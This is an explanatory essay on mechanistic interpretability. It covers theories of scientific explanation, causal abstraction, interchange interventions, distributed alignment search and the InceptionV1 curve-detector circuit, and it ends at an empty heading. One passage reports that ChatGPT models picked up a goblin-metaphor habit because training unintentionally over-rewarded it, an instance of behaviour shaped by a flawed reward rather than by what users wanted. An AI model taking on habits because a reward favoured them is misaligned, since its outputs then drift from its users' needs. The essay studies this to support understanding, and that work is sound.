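# Does translating a system's internal operations into a causal account explain its behaviour?

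## What counts as explaining what an algorithm or a trained network does?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain trained neural networks by finding the internal causal parts that produce their behaviour. Biologists who study brains have only scarce, noisy recordings, whereas anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every number in it, change any of them, and repeat an experiment with exactly the same result. Yet developers often cannot say why a network gave a particular answer. In late 2025, Anthropic wrote of large language models on its interpretability research page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that the same team had shifted much of its effort away from trying to fully understand networks' mechanisms.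 It now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months, such as finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine neuroscientists with unlimited power to record and alter neural activity, and note that many authors over the decades have thought such scientists would still be far from explaining thought. Researchers often already have that power over artificial networks. What is still missing from an explanation of these networks, and would restating their internal numbers as a causal account that people can follow supply it?

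### Programs and networks

An algorithm is a definite procedure for turning an input into an output. In long addition, for example, you add the rightmost digits, carry if the sum exceeds 9, and move left. A programmer who codes this procedure chooses each step for a purpose, and if the total is wrong, another programmer can look for the faulty line.

A neural network is arithmetic too, done by simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple rule to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

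Geiger and colleagues describe a network small enough to check by hand, with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. One unit in the first hidden layer has a weight of 1 on the first input and −1 on the second, so inputs of 1 and 0 give it an activation of 1. A second unit has these weights reversed, so the same inputs give it −1, which is set to 0. If the two inputs are equal, both units have an activation of 0. Two more units do the same for the third and fourth inputs, and the later layers compare the results. When every input is 0 or 1, the output is zero if both pairs match or neither does, and positive if only one does. Someone with only the weights could calculate every output by hand without noticing that the network tests whether the pairs are either both equal or both unequal.

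Geiger and colleagues set those weights by hand, but in practice weights come from training. A computer starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) put it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown". Programmers write the code that trains and runs the network, but that code contains instructions for multiplying, adding and adjusting weights, not rules of French grammar or chess.

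Ayonrinde and Jaburi find it paradoxical that researchers have complete knowledge of a network at its lowest level, yet it isn't obvious how to get from that knowledge to understanding. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), Thompson makes this less puzzling by arguing that whether something is a black box depends on what one wants to know about it. A network is transparent to someone who wants its exact mathematical function, but may be opaque to someone with another goal. The problem is then to distinguish these goals, which people tend to conflate.

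### Describing, predicting, controlling, explaining

A woman with a headache takes two aspirin tablets at noon, and by one o'clock the pain has gone. This only describes what happened, and more detail, such as the brand, the glass of water, or her pain out of ten every five minutes, would only make the description longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the similar example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species' appearance accurately without explaining anything about the species.

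If her headache eases every time she takes the tablets, she can predict the relief. Her husband can predict it too, from the empty blister pack in the bin, but the pack doesn't cause the relief. She can control the relief, rather than just predict it, if taking the tablets makes the difference, which a randomised trial can establish. But a trial can show that a drug brings about recovery without revealing how, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out. Bayer put aspirin on the market in 1899, but nobody showed how it relieved pain until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane found that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that make nerves more sensitive to pain. Being able to explain something doesn't guarantee control over it either. Geologists can explain earthquakes that they have no means of stopping.

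The gap between control and explanation matters most for networks, because they are so easy to control. A researcher can switch off a unit and see the behaviour change, which can show that the unit matters without showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, illustrate the problem with work on zebra finches. Silencing a certain song region of the bird's brain disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song comes back. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits further along, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself does. A related effect occurs in networks. When researchers remove one component, later components partly compensate for the loss, by amounts that vary with the input.

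### What "why did it do that?" can ask

Thompson also observes that explanations answer why-questions about a phenomenon, never about an object as such, so "explaining the brain" can only be shorthand. The same is true of "explaining the network". Researchers have to name the explanandum, the particular behaviour to be explained. Hu and colleagues want them to do so precisely enough to settle what kind of internal organisation an explanation must capture. This is harder than it sounds, because one short question can have several explananda.

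According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the language models behind ChatGPT began with GPT-5.1 to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and did so more often with each generation. Suppose a user asks for help with a faulty program and the model calls the fault a little goblin. Why did it do that?

The user may want to know why the model chose this word rather than another, and the answer then depends on which alternative they have in mind. What made it choose "goblin" over "gremlin" may have had no bearing on why it named a creature at all instead of writing "bug". Or the user may be asking how a network produces metaphors, including which parts detect that a comparison would fit and how those parts help produce a suitable noun. Or they may be asking how the model acquired this habit.

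OpenAI answered the historical question of where the habit came from. Part of the models' training rewards some answers over others, and the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality unintentionally gave especially high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. This is a good explanation of the habit's origin, but it doesn't describe what happens inside the network between the user's question and the word "goblin".

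Controlling the behaviour didn't require an explanation of it either. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the standing instructions for GPT-5.5 in coding work twice told the model never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Anyone who disliked the goblin references could have written that rule without knowing about the rewards.

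Mechanistic interpretability has concentrated on how trained networks produce their behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes using a mathematical theory of training, called "learning mechanics", to explain how the mechanisms develop. People disagree about whether an account of a mechanism is incomplete without the history of its development.

### Four accounts of explanation

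Carl Hempel's account of explanation was the standard one for much of the twentieth century. He held that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction requires. For example, we can deduce where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity. The deduction shows that the event was to be expected, which is what Hempel took understanding it to mean.

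Two counterexamples did lasting damage to the account. In the first, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, which seems to explain the shadow's length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is that tall. The second is an argument from the philosopher Wesley Salmon: all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant; John Jones regularly takes them; therefore John Jones fails to get pregnant. The premises are true and the argument is valid, but the pills are not the reason he fails to get pregnant.

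This problem applies directly to networks, because running one is a sort of deduction. The output follows with certainty from the weights, the input and the rules of arithmetic. If deduction were enough for explanation, every run would already explain its own output. Hempel could object that the weights of a single network are hardly a law of nature. But there is no agreed account of what makes something a law, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel himself found the problem "highly recalcitrant".

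In James Woodward's 2003 account, an explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome and need not cite a law. One variable causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, where an intervention is an experimental change that can affect the second only through the first. An explanation must let people answer what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The pills don't explain why John Jones did not become pregnant, since he would not have become pregnant without them either. The shadow doesn't explain the pole's height, since lengthening the shadow with a lower lamp leaves the pole unchanged. The relationships used in an explanation need to hold only over some range of interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a spring, which pulls back in proportion to how far one stretches it until one stretches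 it too far. A claim about the inside of a network may well be similarly limited, reliable for some inputs and interventions and wrong beyond them.

The aspirin trial already explains something by Woodward's standard, because it shows that the headache would have lasted without the tablets. The philosophers known as new mechanists also want an explanation to identify a mechanism, meaning parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon. The mechanistic explanation of a nerve impulse covers the cell membrane, the channels in it, the ions on either side and the order in which the channels open and close. Philosophers disagree about how much detail is enough. Carl Craver considers even the celebrated Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse only a "mechanism sketch", because it left out how the channels open at the molecular level. Critics reply that omitting detail can improve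 an explanation.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, hold that interpretability researchers are looking for this kind of explanation. They add that mechanisms nest inside one another. The firing of a neuron, for example, is one step in a larger mechanism and also the product of a smaller one. They conclude that researchers shouldn't assume a network has a single true division into parts.

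The remaining account comes from the study of vision. Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the device does and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers and shops think is fair: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr notes that these conditions mathematically define addition. The middle level is how the register adds, which includes its notation for numbers and its procedure, for instance decimal digits and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which could be wires or a child with a pencil. The levels are only loosely connected,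 so the right explanation of a given phenomenon may lie at only one or two of them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these three levels to networks. The bottom level is the multiplication of weights and activations on computer chips. Engineers know essentially everything about that level, but people lack an understanding of the upper two.

### Two proposals, and a doubt about both

One proposal is that explaining a system's behaviour means giving a causal translation of it, which restates its internal operations as a causal model that people can follow. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. The translation of the small network above would use roughly these variables: whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and an output for whether the first two variables have the same value. Geiger and colleagues treat such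 explanations as causal explanations in Woodward's sense, and give formal conditions for when the simpler model is faithful to a detailed model of the system.

The other proposal is that explaining behaviour means tracing it to an embodied theory, which is the set of claims about a subject that a program or network contains. For example, a chess program moves its rook to an open file because its author believed that rooks belong on open files and wrote that belief into the way the program scores positions. No author wrote a theory into a trained network, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. This is the closest current view to the proposal, though they mean mainly explanations of the network's own outputs, and reading these as a theory of chess or any other subject takes a further step.

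The proposals can differ over a single output. Suppose a cash register with a worn part charges 12 for two items at 5 each. A causal translation that includes the worn part accounts for the 12. The theory of addition gives 10, so it can only classify the 12 as a mistake. But a causal account of the register's wheels and wires doesn't help explain why it adds prices at all, which requires the theory.

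Each proposal could also succeed on its own terms and still fail to explain the system's behaviour. A causal translation might answer every what-if question correctly but at a level irrelevant to what the person was asking, or the rules for translating might be so lax that almost any system would pass. A network might embody a theory that has no effect on what the network does. Experiments cited by Hu and colleagues give some support to this last possibility. Researchers could read properties of language from a network's activations even though the task it had learned did not require them.

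## How is a network's internal activity translated into a causal account?

The claim that a network works like a diagram of boxes and arrows becomes testable once researchers specify which states of the network correspond to which boxes. They can then alter those states and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. The theory of causal abstraction gives exact conditions for passing this check, and Geiger and colleagues use it to work out what it takes for a system to carry out an algorithm.

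### Two causal models of one task

Their example is a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. A participant sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. If the first pair is two diamonds and the second is a smiling face and a frowning one, the answer is no, because the diamonds match and the faces don't. If the first pair were a diamond and a circle, the answer would be yes, because neither pair would match. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, but pigeons have not.

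The obvious algorithm compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues build it from three XNOR gates, which are circuit components that take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if the inputs match and 0 if they don't. The variables A1 to A4 represent the four pictures, and each is 0 or 1. The first gate compares A1 with A2 and outputs B1, and the second compares A3 with A4 and outputs B2. The third compares B1 with B2 and outputs the answer C, which is 1 for yes.

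This circuit is a causal model, written M = (V, F). V is the set of variables, here the seven just named, each with its possible values. F is the set of their rules, which Geiger and colleagues call mechanisms. B1, B2 and C each have an XNOR gate as their mechanism. The four inputs depend on no other variable, so their mechanisms hold them at 0 unless a different input is given. Run(M) is the full list of values computed by working forward from the inputs.

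A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. On the input (1,1,0,1), for example, B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and the answer is 0. Fixing B2 at 1 stops it from responding to A3 and A4, but C still responds to B2, so the answer becomes 1. Other interventions change a mechanism without freezing it, for instance by turning an XNOR gate into an AND gate. Geiger and colleagues count any such operation on a model as an intervention. M_i denotes the model M after intervention i.

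The small network whose weights Geiger and colleagues set by hand is also a causal model. Its inputs are X1 to X4, the units of its two hidden layers are H1 to H4 and K1 to K4, and its output is Y. The table lists all the mechanisms and shows the calculation for two example inputs. In the mechanisms, max(0, …) turns a negative sum into 0.

| Unit | Mechanism | Input (1,1,0,1) | Input (1,0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
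| H1 | max(0, X1 − X2) | 0 | 1 |
| H2 | max(0, X2 − X1) | 0 | 0 |
| H3 | max(0, X3 − X4) | 0 | 0 |
| H4 | max(0, X4 − X3) | 1 | 1 |
| K1 | max(0, H1 + H2 − H3 − H4) | 0 | 0 |
| K2 | max(0, H3 + H4 − H1 − H2) | 1 | 0 |
| K3 | max(0, H1 + H2) | 0 | 1 |
| K4 | max(0, H3 + H4) | 1 | 1 |
| Y | max(0, K1 + K2 − 0.99 × K3 − 0.99 × K4) | 0.01 | 0 |

An output of 0 means yes and a positive output means no. The network's output means no for (1,1,0,1), where only the first pair matches, and yes for (1,0,0,1), where neither pair matches. The three gates give the same answers.

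The two weights of −0.99 are needed only when differences come in several sizes. For inputs of 0 and 1, K1 + K2, the gap between the two pairs' differences, is already enough. With inputs (3,1,5,1), neither pair matches, so the answer should be yes, but K1 + K2 is 2. Subtracting 0.99 × 6 takes the sum below zero and the output to 0. A weight of exactly −1 would remove the 0.01 that signals no in the table. Even with −0.99, the network matches the algorithm only within limits, just as the spring obeys its law only until it is overstretched. If one pair differs by 1 and the other by 200, the output is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, and the network wrongly answers no.

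### When the simple model is faithful to the detailed one

Agreement on answers is a weak requirement, since many different algorithms solve the task. Causal abstraction also requires agreement about interventions. Let L be the low-level model (the network) and H the high-level one (the algorithm). Two functions connect them. The alignment map, τ (tau), takes a complete state of the network to a complete state of the algorithm. A second function, ω (omega), takes an intervention on the network to an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every low-level intervention i that ω covers,

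τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it, and then map the result up to the algorithm. On the right side, we first map the intervention up to the algorithm, then run the algorithm under it. If both routes always give the same result, the models match in what would happen under each of these interventions, as well as in what does happen.

The definition also requires every state and every intervention of the algorithm to have at least one counterpart in the network, though the network may have states with no counterpart in the algorithm. The interventions must be modular, meaning that the order of interventions on different variables makes no difference, and a later intervention on a variable overrides an earlier one on the same variable. Without modularity, it would be hard to say that an intervention had changed one thing and left the rest alone.

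The most intuitive kind of exact transformation ignores detail. Geiger and colleagues call it a constructive abstraction. It assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, and a map computes that variable's value from the group's state. In the example, B1 gets the units H1 and H2, and B2 gets H3 and H4. The map for B1 gives 1 if H1 and H2 are equal and 0 if they aren't. C gets the output unit, Y, and its map gives 1 if Y is 0. The second hidden layer has no high-level counterpart.

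*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) breaks any constructive abstraction down into three operations. The first drops the variables that have no counterpart, here K1 to K4, and connects their causes directly to their effects. The second merges each group of variables into one, so H1 and H2 become a single variable with values such as (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The third merges values. The pairs (1,0) and (0,1) differ over which input was larger, but this doesn't matter for the task, so both become "different". These operations reduce the network to the three-gate circuit.

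The maps must leave out some states of the network. Suppose someone presents four identical pictures and forces H1 and H2 both to 5, a state that no input can produce. The two activations are equal, so the map for B1 would classify the first pair as matching, and the algorithm would output yes. But the network adds the two activations, and a total of 10 represents a large difference, so its output is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which means no. The abstraction holds only if the map is undefined for such states, which limits the account to states that some input can produce.

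### Interchange interventions

The interchange intervention is a convenient way to change a group of units' activations using only values the network itself has produced. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the group's activations. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, replaces the group's activations with the recorded ones, and lets the later layers finish the calculation.

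Suppose the base input is (1,1,0,1) and the source is (0,1,1,1). The values in the source's first pair differ and those in its second pair match, so its answer, like the base's, is no. The other input in the table would be a poor source because its second pair is the same as the base's, so swapping in its first pair would only turn the base into that input. The source sets H1 and H2 to 0 and 1. These two activations are then transplanted into the run on the base, where H3 and H4 are 0 and 1. The second hidden layer becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, and the output is max(0, −1.98) = 0, which means yes.

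The algorithm predicts this yes, even though both original answers were no. B1 takes the value 0 from the source and B2 keeps its value of 0 from the base, so they match. There would be no reason to expect this result if the first hidden layer had already fixed the final answer, or if H1 and H2 held something other than the relation within the first pair.

Suppose a researcher had paired B1 with H1 alone. H1 is 0 for the first pair of the base, where the pictures match, and also 0 for the first pair of the source, where they don't. Transplanting it therefore changes nothing, and the network still answers no where the algorithm predicts yes. This mismatch comes from the proposed alignment, since the network and the algorithm are the same as before.

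Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the base and source are always the same input, it measures only how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer. With the correct alignment, the hand-built network scores 100 per cent. The 16 inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for swapping B1, another 256 for B2, and 4,096 for swapping both from separate sources. It isn't necessary to run them all, because every swap produces a first hidden layer that some ordinary input also produces, and the network answers all 16 inputs correctly.

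Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers use the percentage of swaps on which their outputs match as a graded measure of faithfulness (Asiaee, 2026, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*). This measure is limited because it compares only final outputs and depends on which swaps the researcher counts. The same network and algorithm can therefore score differently on two sets of inputs.

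### Recarving the variables

So far each variable of the algorithm has had its own units. But we can also describe the same system with different variables, which may reveal a simple structure. Geiger and colleagues call a change of variables a translation if it is one-to-one, meaning that each state in the old description corresponds to exactly one in the new. This sense is narrower than that of a causal translation, which may discard detail. Geiger and colleagues also use the less confusing term "recarving" the variables.

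They illustrate it with a circuit that solves the same task differently. Its variable D1 holds whether the first pair matches, as B1 did. But D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output C copies D2, so D1 has no effect. We can define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. This loses no information, because anyone who knows B1 and B2 can work out D1 and D2.

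The value of the new B2 shows whether the second pair matches. The final answer is yes exactly when both pairs match or neither does. So in the new variables the circuit has the same causal structure as the three gates, although no part of it compares A3 with A4 by themselves.

The interventions become stranger, however, because fixing B1 at 1 in the three-gate algorithm corresponds to both fixing D1 at 1 in this circuit and giving D2 a new mechanism that compares only A3 and A4. Fixing D1 alone would not change the output. The result is still an exact transformation, because Geiger and colleagues count such a combined change as a legitimate intervention.

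They combine these steps into a relation they call abstraction-under-translation. A high-level model is an abstraction-under-translation of a system if one can recarve the system's variables and then group the new ones so that the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the result. At first they propose only that an algorithm must stand in this relation to a system for the system to implement it. By the end of the paper they are inclined to accept that implementation is nothing more than this relation, though they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. They place no limit on the recarving, but they discuss a proof by other researchers that unlimited recarving lets almost any algorithm fit.

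### Why a rotation was needed

The circuit with the idle variable is contrived, but a causal account of a trained network does need some variables other than the individual units, because training doesn't give each quantity its own unit. The next layer takes weighted sums of activations, so it can use a quantity spread over twenty units about as easily as one stored in a single unit. Connectionists, the researchers who promoted neural networks as models of the mind in the 1980s, already knew that training tends to produce such overlapping, distributed codes.

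Manhattan's street grid offers a comparison. Its avenues run about 29 degrees off true north, so a person walking up one moves both north and east. Neither compass coordinate alone measures the distance walked along the avenue, but a single coordinate can if the axes are rotated to line up with the streets.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tiny network with the same problem. The network computes AND, so its output should be positive only when both inputs are 1. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable for each input and combines the two at the end. The network has two hidden units. The first unit's activation is 0.94 times the first input minus 0.34 times the second, and the second unit's is 0.34 times the first input plus 0.94 times the second. The output is the sum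 of the two activations minus 1.8. For the input (1,1), the activations are 0.60 and 1.28, so the output is 0.08. The other three inputs give negative outputs, so the network always answers correctly.

Suppose the first hidden unit corresponds to the variable for the first input. The base input is (0,1), with activations of −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input is (1,1). In the algorithm, giving the first variable its value from the source should change the answer to true, since both variables will then be 1. In the network, the same swap changes the first activation to 0.60, and the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still false, so the alignment fails.

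The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. If the two inputs are treated as a point on a plane, the hidden layer rotates that point by 20 degrees. Undoing the rotation gives coordinates of (0,1) for the base and (1,1) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1,1). Rotating that point forward again gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, or true, as the algorithm predicted. A researcher who had tested only single units would have concluded, because of a bad choice of axes, that the network doesn't run this algorithm.

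### Searching for the alignment

The angle in that example was known in advance, but nobody knows which rotation to use in a trained network with hundreds of activations per layer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore proposed learning the rotation, using a method they call distributed alignment search.

The researcher first writes down a candidate algorithm, picks a layer, and decides how many dimensions of that layer to reserve for each of the algorithm's variables. The computer then draws a base and one or more sources, and calculates what the algorithm would output after the corresponding swap. That output serves as the correct answer. Next, the computer carries out the same swap in the network. It rotates the layer's activations for both inputs, replaces the reserved dimensions of the base with those of the source, rotates back, and lets the later layers run. With one source, the activations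 that continue through the network are

R⁻¹(the kept part of R h_base + the swapped part of R h_source).

In this formula, h_base and h_source are the layer's activations on the two inputs, R is the rotation, and R⁻¹ undoes it. A rotation here is any change of axes that keeps them at right angles to one another and preserves their scale. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old activations, and the change loses no information.

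If the network's output differs from the algorithm's, the computer adjusts the rotation, R, slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. This is how networks are trained, except that here only R changes, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also stresses this point. The search can therefore only look for axes along which the network already behaves as the algorithm predicts, and can't teach the network the task. Interchange-intervention accuracy then measures how well the search has succeeded.

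In the original experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks with three layers of 16 or 32 units on the same-or-different task. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the test objects were all new, so the networks could not succeed by memorising them. They answered every test item correctly. The question was whether they compared each pair and then compared the results, as psychologists suppose people do.

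In the first layer of the 16-unit network, with eight dimensions reserved for each of the two relations, the learned alignment was 100 per cent accurate. Random guessing would score about 50. A search through groups of neighbouring units, without rotation, reached at most 60 per cent. The single-unit alignment closest to the learned one reached 73, so the search evidently missed some good groupings. That makes 73 the fairer figure for comparison, though it is still far below 100. The learned alignment's accuracy also depended on how many dimensions were reserved, falling to 88 per cent with one per relation instead of eight.

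The choice of layer mattered even more. The best accuracy was 57 per cent in the second layer of the same network and 50 per cent in the third. A plausible reason is that the network had by then combined the two relations into an answer and no longer held two separate quantities to swap.

Some of these figures make the method look better than it is, because they are the best of three attempts at learning the rotation and were measured on the same swaps used to learn it. The usual practice is now stricter. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes scoring the alignment on new swaps. Its version also reserves a separate set of dimensions for activity irrelevant to the algorithm's variables.

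### What a perfect score can hide

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested rival algorithms. One had a single intermediate variable, for whether the first pair matches, and computed the rest in the final step. It scored up to 99 per cent, which is unsurprising because it is the three-gate algorithm with one variable removed. Another used the identity of the first object as its intermediate variable. It never scored above 55 per cent, even though it also solves the task perfectly, so the test can reject an algorithm that gives all the right answers.

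The researchers then tested whether the network stored the relation within the first pair itself, or stored the two objects separately and left a later layer to compare them. Swapping the dimensions that held the relation could not settle this, because if the objects were stored separately, a swap would move both and so preserve the relation between them. The researchers therefore searched within those dimensions for a second rotation that would isolate the identity of the first object. It scored about 51 per cent, close to chance, which suggests that the network stored the relation itself.

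The same check gave a different result in BERT, an early language model that the researchers had adapted to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car. The proposed algorithm determines whether the first word entails the second, then reverses the result if the sentences contain a negation. With 256 dimensions for each of the algorithm's two variables, the alignment reached 100 per cent in BERT's ninth layer. But the dimensions for entailment could be split into one part for each word with 98 per cent accuracy, so they stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

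The perfect score was correct because swapping both words does swap the relation between them, so the interventions had the effects that the algorithm predicted. But the variable's label suggested that BERT had already computed the entailment by that layer, and the further test made this doubtful. A causal translation can therefore correctly predict the effects of interventions and still mislead people about what the network has computed by a given layer.

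The search might also create an alignment instead of finding one. To test for this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran it on networks with random, untrained weights, which solved the task no better than chance. In small networks, no rotation raised the score. The score began to rise once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because the search had so many random directions to exploit. They concluded that the method can't build new behaviour out of random structure. That seems too generous for the largest networks, where the method could steer the output to some extent even though there was no learned algorithm to find.

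### From small networks to language models

Asiaee credits work from 2023 with bringing distributed alignment search to large language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the method to Llama, Meta's family of language models, to find the variables of an addition procedure that the model uses for cyclic concepts such as months.

The search is harder to run on larger networks. Each search covers only the place the researcher has chosen, and the results for the three small layers showed that an alignment can be perfect in one place and absent in the next. *PLOT* (2026) points out that finding the right place can mean fitting and scoring an alignment at many places in turn. Its method instead starts by comparing the effects of intervening on the algorithm's variables with the effects of intervening on many candidate parts of the network, and matches the two sets of effects jointly.

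Rotations may also be too restrictive, because they can only find quantities that lie along straight directions at right angles to one another. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, generalise the theory to cover cases such as three concepts that share a two-dimensional space, where no rotation can give each concept its own axis. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them non-linearly, with the direction of the activations encoding the symbol and their magnitude encoding its position in the sequence. Researchers need a more flexible alignment map to find such codes, so *Parasite Features* (2026) defines an alignment map as any learned one-to-one function. However, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in large language models that required a non-linear map.

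## Why would such a translation count as an explanation?

If a causal translation keeps passing its interchange interventions, people can use it to predict how the network would behave if they altered its internal states. The new mechanists, philosophers who want explanations to identify mechanisms, give a reason to think the translation also explains the network's behaviour. Biologists explain systems that nobody designed, such as nerve cells, by finding their mechanisms. Nobody designed the inner organisation of a trained network either, so its behaviour seems to need the same kind of explanation.

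### What a mechanism has to have

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver set out the best-known criteria in 2000. They held that a mechanism consists of entities, which are its parts, and activities, which are the ways those parts produce change. It runs regularly from set-up to termination conditions, and its organisation determines what the parts produce together. In a toilet cistern, the entities include a float, a lever and a valve. Flushing starts the mechanism by emptying the tank. The float sinks and pulls down the lever, which opens the valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes. The same parts could not control the water level if they were disconnected.

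In 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen similarly argued that an explanation should identify the parts, the function each part performs, and how the parts are organised to produce the phenomenon. They called this "explaining why by explaining how".

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies these ideas to neural networks (XAI is short for explainable AI). In an image classifier, the entities include units, connections and layers, and the activities include multiplying by weights and setting negative sums to zero. The process starts when the network receives an image and ends when it has a probability for each category. But this list would fit any image classifier, so it can't explain why a particular one behaves as it does. Rabiza therefore uses three strategies that mechanists have described in the life sciences. Decomposition breaks a system's behaviour into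 simpler functions, localisation finds the part that performs each function, and recomposition builds a model from those parts to see whether it behaves like the original.

### Why separate findings may not add up

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) contrast this approach with what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, which uses a separate method for each question someone has about an AI system. One such method, LIME, fits a simple formula to a classifier's behaviour to show which features of an input mattered most. Another calculates what a rejected loan applicant would have had to change to be approved. These methods can help the applicant, but they don't describe how the network gets from input to output, so they are a poor guide to how it will treat unfamiliar inputs.

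Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this. A method that highlights the important part of the image would pick out the label, but wouldn't explain why the label influenced the classification more than the apple did. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found units that respond to both images and text. Knowing this made it easy to explain the mistake and predict similar ones.

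Kästner and Crook doubt that applying more of these methods would close the gap. Each method picks up one kind of information, just as an EEG records the brain's electrical activity but not its structure, and the results stay unconnected until someone works out how the system's parts fit together. They conclude that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole. The CLIP example supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that examining a network's internals can reveal things that external testing misses, but one fact about one group of units was enough to explain the mistake without an account of the rest of the network.

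### Taking apart a curve detector

Kästner and Crook's main case, which Rabiza also uses, is a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues found the circuit in work published in 2020 and 2021. It has about 50,000 parameters (the weights and other numbers that training adjusts) spread over five early layers.

The researchers first made an artificial image for each unit in these layers that activated it as strongly as possible. They used these images to label the units and sort them into families, such as units for lines, curves or colour contrasts. They then worked backwards from the curve detectors, examining the connection weights from each earlier layer until they reached the image. The earliest units in the circuit respond to edges at particular angles. These feed units that respond to rough lines, which feed units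 for lines and slight curves. The curve detectors combine the outputs of those last units.

Many units in a family do the same job at different angles, so the researchers didn't need a separate account for each. Kästner and Crook use this to answer the objection that networks are too big to explain mechanistically. Researchers need to find the repeating patterns among the parameters.

The units might instead have been responding to a few particular curved objects, rather than to curves in general, so the researchers tested them on artificial curves. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made no difference. Finally, they took a blank network, set its weights by hand according to their account, and showed it the same images as InceptionV1. The handmade detectors responded much as the trained ones did.

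Kästner and Crook regard this last step as a severe test, one that the account would probably have failed if it were false. The step shows that the proposed organisation is enough to detect curves. But two systems can respond alike and work differently, so showing that InceptionV1 itself detects curves this way also requires the earlier study of its trained weights. Together, the test and the study make a strong case, but for a circuit containing only about one per cent of the network's parameters. That is far from the account of a whole system that Kästner and Crook want.

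### Redescribing a network and intervening on it

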